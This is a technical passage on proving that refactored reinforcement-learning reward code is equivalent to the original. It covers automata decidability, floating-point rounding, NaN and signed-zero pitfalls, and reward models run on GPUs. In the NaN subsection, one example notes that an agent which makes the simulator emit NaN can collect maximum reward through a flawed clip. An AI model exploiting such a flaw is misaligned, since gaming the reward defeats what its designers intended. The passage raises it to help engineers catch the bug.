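| fail | pass | the rewrite is stronger and permits less |
| fail | fail | neither implies the other |

Zou and colleagues first tried the checker on four pairs with known answers: an assertion with itself, an implication with its converse, "in the same cycle" with "in the next cycle", and `a && b` with `b && a`. It gave the expected verdict each time, in about 0.4 seconds per pair. The third pair contains the same kind of mistake as the coffee example, where one version allows both events in a single step and the other doesn't.

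A pass covers only runs up to the chosen number of cycles. The checker also returns no verdict on assertions that use operators such as "eventually" without a deadline, because no finite run can violate them. When Zou and colleagues compared each of 79 reference assertions with itself, the checker returned no verdict on 12. Eleven contained such operators, and the check on the other timed out.

They then compared the checker's verdicts on 379 assertions from one version of their model with those of JasperGold, a commercial tool. JasperGold confirmed all 144 assertions that the checker had declared equivalent to the reference. With only 144 cases, an error rate of up to about 2% is still plausible. JasperGold also accepted some assertions that the open checker had rejected, called one-sided or left undecided. The open checker's "equivalent" verdicts are therefore much more reliable than its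 others. This is the safer imbalance for approving a refactoring, though some harmless rewrites will fail.

### Where decidability ends

The algorithms so far rely on finitely many states, and mostly on machines that behave deterministically. Relaxing these conditions has very different effects:

| Reward code | Question | Can an algorithm always decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| random transitions | same expected reward for every label sequence? | yes, in polynomial time |
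| random transitions, or other rational weights | one value always at least as high as the other? | no |
| best total over many readings of a trajectory | same value for every sequence? | no, but yes if one version is deterministic |
| unbounded counters | same reward for every sequence? | no, in general |

Equivalence can remain decidable when rewards are random. In *On the Complexity of Equivalence and Minimisation for Q-Weighted Automata*, Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues (2013) give algorithms for comparing two probabilistic automata that emit rewards on their transitions. The algorithms decide whether the automata have the same expected reward on every input, and whether they have the same probability distribution over rewards. If the original adds −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the rewrite adds nothing, the expected rewards are equal but the distributions are not.

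Both algorithms convert the automata into weighted automata with rational weights. A weighted automaton stores a list with one number per state, and each label multiplies the list by a fixed matrix. To compare two weighted automata, Kiefer and colleagues combine them into one that outputs their difference. If the combined automaton has n states, every list it can produce is a weighted sum of the lists it produces for label sequences shorter than n. So if the difference is zero for these short sequences, it is zero for all sequences. An algorithm doesn't have to try every short sequence, because at most n of the lists are linearly independent.

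Their randomized variant was faster than deterministic algorithms in case studies. Any difference it reports is real, but it has a small probability, chosen by the user, of missing one, so an answer of "equivalent" is not strictly a proof.

For these weighted automata, equality is easier to decide than a one-way comparison. Kiefer and colleagues note that no algorithm can decide whether one automaton's value is always at least as high as another's. An engineer who tightens a randomized constraint may therefore have no general method to confirm that the new version is never looser than the original, even though proving that a tidied version is equivalent would be routine.

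Taking a maximum is more harmful because it can make equivalence undecidable. Suppose a reward function tries every way of dividing a trajectory into subtasks, adds up the points for each division and returns the highest total. This is a max-plus automaton, and each division is one of its runs. Krob proved in 1994 that equality is undecidable for this kind of automaton. *The Big-O Problem for Max-Plus Automata is Decidable (PSPACE-Complete)* (2023) shows that a coarser test is decidable, whether one value stays within a constant multiple of the other, but a rewrite that doubles every reward would pass it.

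Several restrictions make equality decidable again. One is to limit the number of runs per input to a fixed maximum, as *Deciding Unambiguity and Sequentiality starting from a Finitely Ambiguous Max-Plus Automaton* (2007) recounts. Another is to require at least one of the two versions to be deterministic, according to *Bideterministic Weighted Automata* (2023). The second restriction helps with refactoring, because a natural way to speed up such a reward function is to replace the search over divisions with a single pass that keeps a few running totals. If that pass is a deterministic automaton, an algorithm can decide whether it matches the original search.

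If both versions are still nondeterministic, it may be possible to make one deterministic first. *Determinization of Min-Plus Weighted Automata is Decidable* (2025) proves that an algorithm can decide whether an equivalent deterministic automaton exists when the lowest total counts, rather than the highest. If one exists, we can eventually find it by listing deterministic automata and checking each against the original.

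Counters are the other common extension, for tasks such as "deliver as many parcels as you collected". *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters to reward machines and shows that the result can express any recursively enumerable language, meaning any set of sequences that a program can recognize. Equivalence is therefore undecidable for these machines in general, for the same reason as for programs. It remains decidable if each counter has a limit. For example, if the robot can carry at most 10 parcels, the counter has 11 possible values, and the code is an ordinary reward machine with more states.

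### The labelling function

A proof that two reward machines are equivalent treats the labels as inputs, so it doesn't cover the code that produces them. In Xu and colleagues' driving task, one event means that the car has left an intersection onto a priority road. Their labelling function reads the road's priority from the next state. If a refactoring reads it from the current state instead, the event depends on the priority of the road the car came from. The reward machine hasn't changed, so comparing it with the old version finds no difference, but the car now gets rewards for different behaviour.

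Labelling functions usually have no loops and return one truth value per event, so a solver can compare them with one query for each event. If the labelling functions agree on every transition and the machines agree on every attainable label sequence, the rewards are equal on every trajectory.

Sometimes a refactoring moves logic between the labelling function and the machine. For example, the labelling function might start to emit o only when the robot already has coffee, so the machine no longer has to check this. Neither part then matches its old version, although the combination may still be correct. If the environment is small enough to list, the search over triples can compare the combinations directly. For each transition, it applies each version's labelling function and passes the result to that version's machine. If a labelling function stores a value, such as whether the robot has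 coffee, the search has to track that value as part of its state.

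## Floating-point arithmetic

The proofs so far treat numbers as exact, but most reward code computes with floating-point numbers, or floats, which have limited precision. A float consists of a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits and a power of two. Python's 64-bit floats have 53 significant binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits. They can represent 0.5 and 0.125 exactly, but not 0.1, because 1/10 can't be written as a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. The float closest to 0.1 is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ too large.

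Each addition also rounds its result to the nearest float, so the order of additions matters:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Float addition is not associative. (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, because 0.1 + 0.2 is rounded to 0.30000000000000004, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6, because 0.2 + 0.3 gives exactly 0.5. An error in the sixteenth decimal place rarely matters by itself, but a threshold can magnify it. If the reward is 1 for a total above 0.6 and 0 otherwise, the reward is 1 for the first sum and 0 for the second.

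### A sum that depends on the Python version

Suppose a task has several parts, each worth a fraction of a point, and the agent gets a reward for reaching a full point. Someone replaces the loop with Python's built-in `sum`:

```python
def original(parts):
    total = 0.0
    for p in parts:
        total = total + p
    return 1 if total >= 1.0 else 0

def rewrite(parts):
    return 1 if sum(parts) >= 1.0 else 0
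```

For ten parts worth 0.1 each, the loop arrives at 0.9999999999999999, so the original returns 0. The rewrite also returns 0 up to Python 3.11, where `sum` keeps a simple running total like the loop. It returns 1 in Python 3.12, which switched `sum` to Neumaier summation. This method keeps a second variable for whatever each addition rounds away and adds it back at the end. The running total is still 0.9999999999999999, but the second variable holds about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, and together they round to 1.0. Python's *Floating Point Arithmetic* confirms that `sum([0.1] * 10) == 1.0` is now true, while adding 0.1 ten times with `+` doesn't give 1.0.

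A solver that models the parts as real numbers would return `unsat`, indicating that the two versions are equivalent, because their exact sums are the same. The versions are not equivalent when the code runs, because the additions round their results. Representing 0.1 by its exact stored value doesn't help, since it doesn't account for this rounding.

The reward can also change without any edit to the reward function. enzbus (2023), in *broken link to A.Neumaier article in built-in sum comment*, describes an assertion in an open-source library that began to fail under Python 3.12. In the simplified example enzbus gives, a list holds five numbers followed by minus their sum. The six numbers add up to exactly 0 in Python 3.11 and about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ in Python 3.12. The new result is more accurate because the six stored numbers don't quite cancel. A core developer agreed that the change was breaking,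 but the maintainers kept it and argued that code shouldn't test floats with `==`. A claim that two reward functions are equivalent should therefore name the Python version.

*How to tell sum, in Python 3.12, that it is adding floats?* shows that even within Python 3.12, `sum` doesn't use the new method for subclasses of `float`. For 2⁵³, 1 and 1, it returns 9007199254740994 if they are ordinary floats and 9007199254740992 if they belong to a subclass. NumPy's `float64` is such a subclass, so `sum(a)` and `sum(a.tolist())` can differ for a `float64` array `a`.

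`functools.reduce(operator.add, parts, 0.0)` shortens the loop without changing any result, because it performs the same additions in the same order. `math.fsum` tracks all the lost digits and rounds only once, so its result shouldn't depend on the order of the list. *Improve accuracy of builtin sum() for float inputs* (rhettinger, 2022) reports that `math.fsum` was about ten times slower than the old `sum`. It suits a reward function whose result should stay the same if its terms are later reordered, but switching to it changes the reward.

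### NaN, infinities and signed zeros

Floats include special values that real numbers lack. One is NaN ("not a number"), the result of an invalid operation such as subtracting infinity from infinity. Almost any calculation with a NaN gives another NaN. Every comparison with a NaN is false except `!=`, even when a NaN is compared with itself (Gadelha, Cordeiro and Nicole, 2020, *An Efficient Floating-Point Bit-Blasting API for Verifying C Programs*).

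Some obvious simplifications are wrong in floating-point arithmetic. Suppose someone rewrites a constraint function's test `speed <= 10` as `not (speed > 10)`. The two tests are equivalent for real numbers, but if a faulty sensor delivers a NaN, the original forbids the step and the rewrite permits it, because both comparisons with NaN are false.

Python's `max` and `min` keep the first item unless a later one is strictly better, so a NaN makes the order of their arguments matter:

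| Expression | Result if `r` is NaN |
|---|---|
| `max(0, r)` | 0 |
| `max(r, 0)` | NaN |
| `max(-1, min(1, r))` | 1 |
| `max(-1, min(r, 1))` | −1 |

The last two lines both appear to clip a reward correctly to the range from −1 to 1. With the third line, however, an agent that makes the simulator produce a NaN gets the highest possible reward. NumPy's `clip` and PyTorch's `clamp` return NaN for a NaN input, so porting either line to tensors with these functions changes the result.

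Hardware designers make similar mistakes. *Equivalence Checking a Floating-point Unit against a High-level C Model* (Mukherjee, Joshi and colleagues, 2016) compares part of an ARM graphics processor with a C program that specifies its behavior. The comparison revealed a bug in the minimum and maximum circuits, which gave a wrong result when both inputs were NaN.

Floating-point arithmetic also has two zeros, 0.0 and −0.0, which compare as equal. *Document 'stability' of builtin min() and max()* (2010) notes that `max` returns the first of several tied items, so `max(0.0, -0.0)` returns 0.0 and `max(-0.0, 0.0)` returns −0.0. The sign can matter when code computes an angle. If `dy` is 0.0, `0.0 - dy` gives 0.0, but the shorter `-dy` gives −0.0. If `dx` is −1, `math.atan2(0.0 - dy, dx)` then returns π and `math.atan2(-dy, dx)` returns −π. A reward based on that angle can change by a multiple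 of 2π.

Infinity usually appears when a result is too large for its format. The largest finite 16-bit float is 65,504. If a and b are both 40,000, computing their average as (a + b)/2 returns infinity because the sum overflows, but a/2 + b/2 returns 40,000.

Before comparing two float results, an engineer has to decide which of these special values count as the same:

| Test | NaN and NaN | 0.0 and −0.0 |
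|---|---|---|
| Python's `==`, Z3's `fpEQ` | different | same |
| Z3's `==` on floats | same | different |
| CrossHair's `diffbehavior` | same | same |

With `fpEQ`, even a function and its exact copy would appear to differ whenever they return NaN. CrossHair's *The Details* describes a special case that treats two NaN results as equal, including inside lists and other containers, which is sensible for refactoring. Z3's `==` is stricter and detects the change in heading where it originates, so it's a good default. A counterexample that involves only the sign of a zero is easy to dismiss if nothing later depends on that sign.

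### Four ways to handle rounding in a proof

The available methods differ in what they guarantee:

| Method | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| a solver's theory of floats | identical results, including special values | can be slow, especially with multiplication and wide formats |
| translation of floats into bit-vectors | the same, if the translation is correct | similar, plus the need to trust the translation |
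| real numbers and a proved error bound | results within a tolerance | says nothing about inputs near a threshold |
| integers or fixed-point numbers in the reward code | identical results in any order | someone has to redesign the reward first |

SMT-LIB's theory of floats defines the result of each basic operation down to the last bit. These definitions follow IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic on most processors. The difference from real numbers shows up in a short query:

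```python
from z3 import Reals, FPs, Float64, RNE, fpAdd, Solver

x, y, z = Reals("x y z")
s = Solver()
s.add((x + y) + z != x + (y + z))
print(s.check())   # unsat

def add(p, q):
    return fpAdd(RNE(), p, q)     # round to the nearest float

a, b, c = FPs("a b c", Float64())
s = Solver()
for v in (a, b, c):
    s.add(v >= 0, v <= 1)         # also excludes NaN
s.add(add(add(a, b), c) != add(a, add(b, c)))
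print(s.check())   # sat
```

The second query has many counterexamples, including 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. `RNE` means rounding to the nearest float, with ties going to the one whose last binary digit is zero. Python normally rounds this way, but IEEE 754 defines four other modes, and a proof for one mode may not hold for another.

Many refactorings change only the branches and perform the same float operations in the same order. For these, the proof can treat each operation as an uninterpreted function and ignore rounding. The encoding can also safely include the few laws that floats obey, such as a + b = b + a. An `unsat` result proves that the two versions are bit-exactly equivalent, while a `sat` result may be a false alarm. The same approach works for functions such as `exp` and `sin`, which SMT-LIB's float theory doesn't include, as long as both versions call the same implementation.

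The corrected rewrite in the running example gives identical results even if `dist` and `speed` are floats, because it adds the collision, distance and speed terms in the same order as the original. Moving the collision term to the end of the sum would keep the totals equal for integers but not for all floats.

### What float solvers have proved

The best evidence comes from compilers. *Alive-FP*, by Menendez, Nagarakatte and Gupta, used Z3's floating-point theory to check small algebraic simplifications in LLVM that are supposed to preserve every bit of the result, sometimes assuming that special values don't occur. The paper expressed these simplifications as 104 rules, seven of which were wrong.

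Four of the seven involved dividing by, or taking a remainder with, an undefined value, which is of little relevance to Python. The other three could easily happen in reward code:

- LLVM simplified 0 − (−0 − x) to x. For x = −0.0, the original gives 0.0 and the simplified version gives −0.0.
- LLVM simplified (0 − x) + x to 0 if the subtraction carried a flag that rules out NaN and infinity. If x is NaN anyway, the result depends on what the flag means. The simplification is correct if breaking the promise makes every later result meaningless, and wrong if it only makes the subtraction return an arbitrary number. LLVM's manual didn't settle this.
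- LLVM replaced "convert an integer to a float, then add a constant" with "add the constant, then convert". Take the integer 16,777,217 and the constant −1. A 32-bit float has only 24 significant binary digits, so the integer rounds to 16,777,216 and the original gives 16,777,215. The new version subtracts first and gives 16,777,216.

The solver did not finish on three of the 104 rules in any float format. With wider formats, it also failed on other rules: it returned `unknown`, ran out of memory or did not finish. These rules are only a few instructions long, so a reward function with many multiplications may well be too hard for a direct query.

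The time a floating-point proof takes can depend heavily on which inputs it covers. In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, proving that ARM's C model of 32-bit addition matched a reference took 26 minutes over all inputs. It took 78 seconds when both inputs were ordinary numbers, but almost 19 minutes when both were subnormal (the tiny values between zero and the smallest ordinary float). If a reward can't involve subnormal numbers, a precondition that excludes them may make the query much faster. A proof split into cases is complete only if the cases cover every combination of inputs. Mukherjee and colleagues' five cases each paired two inputs of the same kind, such as two infinities, so only the full run covers sums like infinity plus 1.

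A solver's float operation may also not be the one the code uses. Three common definitions of a remainder give different results:

| Operation | 5 and 3 | −5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Python's `%` | 2 | 1 |
| C's `fmod`, Python's `math.fmod`, LLVM's `frem` | 2 | −2 |
| IEEE 754's remainder, Python's `math.remainder` | −1 | 1 |

SMT-LIB uses the last definition, so Lopes and colleagues had to treat LLVM's `frem` as an exception when they built Alive2. Menendez and colleagues found that the version of Z3 they used implemented `fmod` by mistake. The problem came up again when researchers tested LLVM with a fuzzer, which generates test cases automatically. KAIST's *We found a wrong approximation of Alive2* reports that Alive2 and LLVM handled `frem` differently. Reward code often uses remainders to keep angles within one turn, so it's worth testing this translation on a few negative numbers.

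Lopes and colleagues also had to decide what happens when code reads the bits of a NaN as an integer. Many bit patterns stand for NaN, and processors differ in which ones they produce. Either of the two obvious rules would make some of LLVM's existing optimizations incorrect, and the LLVM community hadn't agreed on a rule. Alive2 lets the integer be any of the NaN patterns. This matters for reward code only if something hashes or compares the raw bytes of a result.

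### Translating floats into bit-vectors

A tool can also turn float operations into operations on bit-vectors, so it can use solvers without a theory of floats. Gadelha and colleagues did this for ESBMC, a bounded model checker for C. Each operation splits the floats into sign, exponent and significant bits, calculates with extra bits, rounds the result, and packs the parts back together. Multiplication is slow because the product of two 53-bit numbers can have 106 bits, and the solver has to process all of them before rounding.

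ESBMC originally modelled floats as fixed-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits after the point. In that model, 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, so ESBMC could verify a C program whose assertion fails at run time. A fixed-point proof is valid only for code that uses fixed-point numbers.

To compare solvers, Gadelha and colleagues ran ESBMC on 466 C programs, with limits of 15 minutes and 15 GB of memory for each:

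| Solver | Own float theory | Translation into bit-vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Boolector | none | 421 |
| MathSAT | 414 | 329 |
| Z3 | 390 | 387 |

Each number is a count of the programs that ESBMC verified correctly. None of the solvers led to a wrong answer. ESBMC verified the most programs with Boolector, although Boolector had no floating-point theory. MathSAT did much better with its own floating-point method than without it, especially on programs with chains of multiplications. These results date from 2020, and the ranking is out of date because Boolector's developers have since released a successor, Bitwuzla, that supports floats directly. A second solver or encoding may still be worth trying when a float query doesn't finish.

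### Bounding the rounding error

When a bit-exact proof fails because the results really do differ slightly, it may be enough to prove that the difference is small. Let u be the largest relative error of a single rounding, which is 2⁻⁵³ for 64-bit floats. If nothing overflows, the computed value of (a + b) + c is

((a + b)(1 + δ₁) + c)(1 + δ₂),

where δ₁ and δ₂ are at most u in size. Multiplying this out gives a + b + c, plus an error of about (a + b)(δ₁ + δ₂) + cδ₂. The leftover term contains δ₁δ₂ and is negligible. The error is therefore at most about 2u(|a| + |b| + |c|). For n numbers, the same argument gives

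error ≤ (n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|).

This is a first-order bound, because it leaves out products of rounding errors. It holds for any order of addition, so two versions that add the same numbers in different orders differ by at most twice as much. The format of the floats makes a great difference:

| Format | u | bound for ten rewards of 0.1 | bound for 1,000 rewards of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
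| 64-bit | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 32-bit | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.06 |
| 16-bit | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0044 | about 490 |

The loop's actual error on ten rewards of 0.1 is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, a sixth of the 64-bit bound. In 16-bit arithmetic, the bound for 1,000 rewards is nearly half the largest possible total, so it guarantees very little. For longer expressions, tools such as Gappa and FPTaylor can prove error bounds automatically.

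If the reward function returns the sum itself, the bound serves as the tolerance ε, whose effect on returns can be much larger than on a single step. If the function compares the sum with a threshold, the bound isn't enough. Let T be the exact total and e the error bound. The solver then looks for rounding errors e₁ and e₂, each at most e in size, such that

T + e₁ ≥ 1 and T + e₂ < 1.

The query will always find some errors if T is 1, but it can't show whether the code ever produces them. Eight parts worth 0.125 each add up to exactly 1.0 both in the loop and in `sum`, because every intermediate total is a multiple of 1/8. With ten parts worth 0.1 each, the loop and `sum` give different rewards. The error bound can't distinguish these two cases. A smaller bound narrows the uncertain range, but the most natural totals, such as a full score, often lie inside it.

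The proof is sound outside that range, because both versions give the same reward when T is further than e from the threshold. An engineer can therefore use the bound for most inputs and a bit-exact query for the rest. If the bit-exact query returns `sat`, running both functions on the counterexample shows whether their rewards differ.

Moving the threshold can remove the uncertain range. If every part is worth a multiple of 0.1, the possible totals are also multiples of 0.1, apart from rounding error. A threshold of 0.95 is then 0.05 away from the nearest totals, 0.9 and 1.0, which is far more than any rounding error in a 64-bit sum of ordinary length. This changes the function's behavior, because the original returned 0 for ten parts worth 0.1 each and the new version would return 1. The change is a bug fix and should be a separate edit from the refactoring.

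### Rewards that are exact by design

The simplest way to avoid rounding is to use a unit that makes every value a whole number, as a core developer suggested in the discussion about Python's `sum`. The example could give 1 point for each tenth and require 10 points. Integer addition is associative, so a loop, `sum` and any parallel version return the same total, and the integer queries from earlier sections apply without changes. For a 32-bit tensor, the proof must also bound the total to rule out overflow.

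The code can also keep using floats if all its values are multiples of a fixed power of two. With multiples of 1/1024, 64-bit addition is exact as long as no total exceeds 2⁴³, or about 8.8 trillion. A weight of 0.1 would become 102/1024, or about 0.0996, a difference that is unlikely to matter for a hand-chosen weight. The code would also have to round each distance and speed from the simulator to the nearest multiple before using it. If the two versions compute a measurement differently, a value near the midpoint between two multiples could still round differently in each.

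### The same code on different machines

The result of a floating-point calculation depends on compiler flags as well as the source code. LLVM's "fast-math" flags allow a compiler to assume there are no NaNs or infinities, ignore the sign of zero, or replace division with multiplication by a reciprocal. The strongest flag, `fast`, also lets it regroup sums. Alive-FP reports such regroupings as errors because they don't preserve every bit. If a build uses this flag, two compilations of an unchanged reward function can give different results, and a bit-exact proof about the source no longer applies to the compiled program.

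A compiler may also merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds only once, and GPU compilers commonly do this by default. In Python, `0.1 * 10 - 1` gives 0, because the product rounds to exactly 1. The merged operation gives about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so a test for `> 0` changes from false to true. SMT-LIB has a matching operation, but the person who writes the query needs to know where the compiler merged the two steps.

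Older processors can round twice. Dickinson (2013) explains that most 32-bit Linux systems at the time rounded results first to 64 significant binary digits and then to 53. In decimal, 1.448 rounds to 1.4, but rounding it first to 1.45 and then up gives 1.5. This is probably one reason why the manual text in CPython's *improve accuracy of builtin sum() for complex inputs* qualifies the claim of better accuracy with "on most builds".

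Porting from NumPy to PyTorch often changes the float precision, since NumPy uses 64-bit floats by default and PyTorch uses 32-bit ones. The closest 32-bit float to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015, so if the port converts a speed of 0.1 back to a Python number and tests `speed > 0.1`, the result is true, although it was false in the original. A 32-bit float that goes up by 1 at each training step stops at 16,777,216, because adding 1 rounds back to the same number, so a bonus that depends on the step count stays the same for the rest of the run. Converting from 32 to 64 bits is always exact, so comparing in 64 bits is safe if both versions start from the same 32-bit inputs and round at the same points. Otherwise, the port needs a tolerance and a separate check of every threshold.

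Parallel code often splits a sum into partial sums, which can change the result. Take the 32-bit floating-point numbers 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1. Adding them from left to right gives 1, because the first 1 is lost to rounding. If one processor adds the first and third numbers while another adds the second and fourth, the total is 2, which is correct. The error bound allows for this difference because it depends on the sizes of the numbers, not on their total.

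On a GPU, the order of addition can vary between runs when threads add their results to a shared total as they finish. The original can then return different results for the same input, so no rewrite can be strictly equivalent to it. A rewrite that adds the numbers in one fixed order is still a refinement if the original could have used that order. PyTorch's `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` selects repeatable versions of many operations and raises an error for those that have none. Otherwise, the comparison has to use either integer rewards or an error bound that covers every order. Rounding the final total to a few decimal places doesn't guarantee the same result, since a total near the midpoint between two rounded values can still round up in one run and down in another.

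## Reward terms computed by a learned model

In many reward functions, a neural network computes part of the reward. A common example is a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score answers. Such a network computes with millions or billions of learned numbers, called weights or parameters, which is far too many for a solver. An equivalence proof may still be possible, depending mainly on whether the rewrite changes only the code around the network or replaces the network itself.

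### When both versions call the same network

If the rewrite leaves the network unchanged, an uninterpreted function can replace the network in the proof, as one did earlier for recursive calls. The proof then assumes only that equal inputs give equal scores, so the solver has to show that both versions send the network the same input and use the score in the same way.

Suppose the reward is twice the network's score minus a cost for speeding, and the network's input is x divided by 10. The rewrite changes only how the code computes the cost:

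```python
from z3 import Function, Real, RealSort, Int, If, Solver

f = Function("f", RealSort(), RealSort())   # the network
x, speed = Real("x"), Int("speed")

cost_1 = If(speed > 10, 2 * (speed - 10), 0)
cost_2 = 2 * If(speed > 10, speed - 10, 0)

s = Solver()
s.add(2 * f(x / 10) - cost_1 != 2 * f(x / 10) - cost_2)
print(s.check())   # unsat
```

The result holds for every network, so it remains valid after retraining if both versions use the new network. It also holds for floats here, because the two versions apply the same operations to equal scores and equal integer costs.

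The proof can fail if the rewrite relies on a property of the network. If someone shortens `max(0, f(x))` to `f(x)`, the solver sets `f(x)` to −1 and reports a difference. If the network's last layer can only produce values between 0 and 1, adding that range to the query as a constraint removes the false alarm.

If the rewrite also changes the scaling from `x / 10` to `x * 0.1`, the query above would still return `unsat`, because the two expressions are equal in real arithmetic. In floating-point arithmetic they can differ. For x = 3, the first gives 0.3 and the second gives 0.30000000000000004. A query with floats returns `sat` because it doesn't require the model to give different inputs the same score. The counterexample may be false, since the actual network might score both inputs the same, but the query also allows a large difference.

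One fix is to make the inputs exactly equal. If the network takes 32-bit inputs, the code can convert the scaled value to 32 bits before the call. Both expressions then round to the same number for whole numbers x up to a million. Scaling by a power of two also works for ordinary values, because `x / 8` and `x * 0.125` give the same float.

The other repair is to prove a limit on how fast f changes. If the score changes by at most L times the change in the input, the rewards for x = 3 differ by at most 2L × 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. For a network with 20 layers, each of which can at most triple a difference, L is 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, and the bound is about 4 × 10⁻⁷. This proves only that the rewards agree within a tolerance, and the bound must also allow for rounding inside the network. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) presents a method for this kind of problem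 that follows one network on two nearby inputs and bounds the difference layer by layer.

For a network that reads text, x has to include everything the network receives, not just the text. Code that scores several answers together usually adds padding to make them equally long. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) varied the amount of padding given to classifiers based on GPT-2, an older language model. The padding was on the left, so more padding gave every real word a higher position number. The predicted label changed in about one in five comparisons, although the text and weights were the same. Numbering only the real words removed the effect. A refactoring that changes the padding can therefore change the reward, even if it passes every answer to the network unaltered.

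### The same input can get different scores

Modeling the network as an uninterpreted function also assumes that the same input always gets the same score. This can fail on real hardware. GPUs usually process several answers at once, in a batch, and the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, may split a long sum differently depending on the batch size. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) shows an example in which the batch size determines how many pieces the kernel adds up separately. This changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding.

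*How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy, 2026) compares a reward model's scores for answers processed one at a time and in batches of eight. The scores were identical to the last bit on a CPU but differed by up to 0.0016 on a GPU.

That test used 32-bit floats. Differences can be much larger in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) reports that, in a test of a language model on 225 questions, switching from single inputs to batches of eight changed the scores of answer options by up to 1.75, with a median of 0.25. Only a handful of the chosen answers changed. Kasa and colleagues found that batch shape could shift up to 56.7 percentage points of predicted probability in bfloat16 but changed no labels in 32-bit arithmetic.

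Small shifts in score can matter in training. If a group of answers would all score within 0.001 of each other, a shift of 0.0016 in some of them can reverse their order. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so it turns these tiny differences into a training signal of normal size.

Repeating the same batch gave exactly the same scores in both Kasa and colleagues' experiments and the test of 225 questions. The score was therefore still a function, but it is more accurately modelled as f(x, c), where x is the answer and c stands for the batch, the hardware and the software versions. With this model, the solver detects that a rewrite that removes empty answers before scoring is not equivalent to the original. If one of eight answers is empty, the rewrite shrinks the batch to seven, which changes c and may change the other seven scores.

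In some networks, the output for an input can depend on the content of the batch as well as its shape. A mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of text to only a few of its many subnetworks. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, these subnetworks have limited capacity, so which ones process a piece of text can depend on what else is in the batch.

One way to make scores repeatable is to use kernels that add numbers in the same order for every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) introduces such kernels and tests them by giving a language model the same prompt 1,000 times, with settings that always choose the most likely next word. The model produced 80 different texts with ordinary kernels and a single text with the new ones. This matters for reward models that write out an assessment before giving a score, because one changed word can affect everything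 after it. The new kernels were slower in a separate test, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests.

*LLM-42* (2026) notes that two widely used inference systems, vLLM and SGLang, support this approach, but describes it as too slow for most live services. *CoRun* (2026) instead fills each batch to a fixed size during text generation. This works with most ordinary kernels because an answer's position in a batch of a given shape doesn't affect its result.

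The same idea could work for a reward model if every batch has the same number of answers and the same padded length. But on Pulipaka and colleagues' GPU, padding all answers to a fixed length reduced the number scored per second by a factor of 3.5 to 4. None of these methods guarantees identical scores on a different type of GPU or with different software.

### The same weights in a new implementation

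A rewrite can also keep the weights but change the code that runs the network, as when a team moves a reward model from Hugging Face's Transformers library to the faster vLLM. Pulipaka and colleagues moved theirs from PyTorch to their own C++ program. The scores changed by up to 0.0000057 on a CPU and 0.0042 on a GPU, so the port was equivalent only within a tolerance.

*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents Emerge, a tool that compares two such implementations. Emerge first matches their inputs and weights, even if one version stores a matrix with rows and columns swapped. When both versions apply the same operation to matching values, it infers that the results match too. This applies the rule for uninterpreted functions to each operation instead of the whole network.

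Where the operations differ, Emerge runs both versions and looks for results that agree. It proposes a general rule from these results and then checks it. For example, an SMT solver proved the rule that cutting a table into pieces 512 columns wide is the same as cutting it into three equal pieces, for tables with 3 × 512 columns. For kernels that a solver can't analyse, Emerge relies on random tests.

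Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs in model implementations and found 8 new problems that developers confirmed. It is useful for checking a port, but its verdict of "equivalent" is weaker than `unsat` for the reward code in earlier sections, because some of its rules rely on tests and it compares the mathematical functions that the two versions compute, not their exact rounding.

### Replacing the network

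If the rewrite uses a network with different weights, a proof has to model the internal computation of both networks. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos et al., 2022) defines several standards of equivalence. Strict equivalence means equal outputs for every allowed input, and approximate equivalence means outputs that always differ by less than a tolerance ε. For classifiers, a looser standard requires only that both networks always choose the same class.

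Their encoding covers networks built from weighted sums and a simple function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. For a weighted sum z, the output h of ReLU satisfies

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0).

The weights are fixed numbers, so the query is piecewise linear and the solver can decide it, given enough time. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and 2 · ReLU(x) − x both equal the absolute value of x, which a solver can prove by checking the cases x ≥ 0 and x < 0. However, each additional ReLU can double the number of cases.

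Eleftheriadis and colleagues ran Z3 on a laptop, with a limit of ten minutes for networks that weren't identical:

| Comparison | Parameters per network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a network and its exact copy | up to 5.6 million | proved, in about 25 minutes for the largest |
| two networks for the same task on 10-bit inputs | about 450 | proved that both always choose the same class |
| larger pairs for that task | about 650 to 4,400 | counterexamples, or no answer |
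| one weight changed | 7,960 | proved approximately equivalent in 30 seconds |
| two weights changed | 7,960 | no answer |

The first row is a poor guide to real comparisons. An exact copy is probably easy to verify because both halves of the formula are the same. The tolerances were also generous, since the proof for a network with one changed weight allowed the outputs to differ by up to 5 in total. Independently trained networks were never strictly equivalent, and Z3 found a counterexample for every such pair within a minute.

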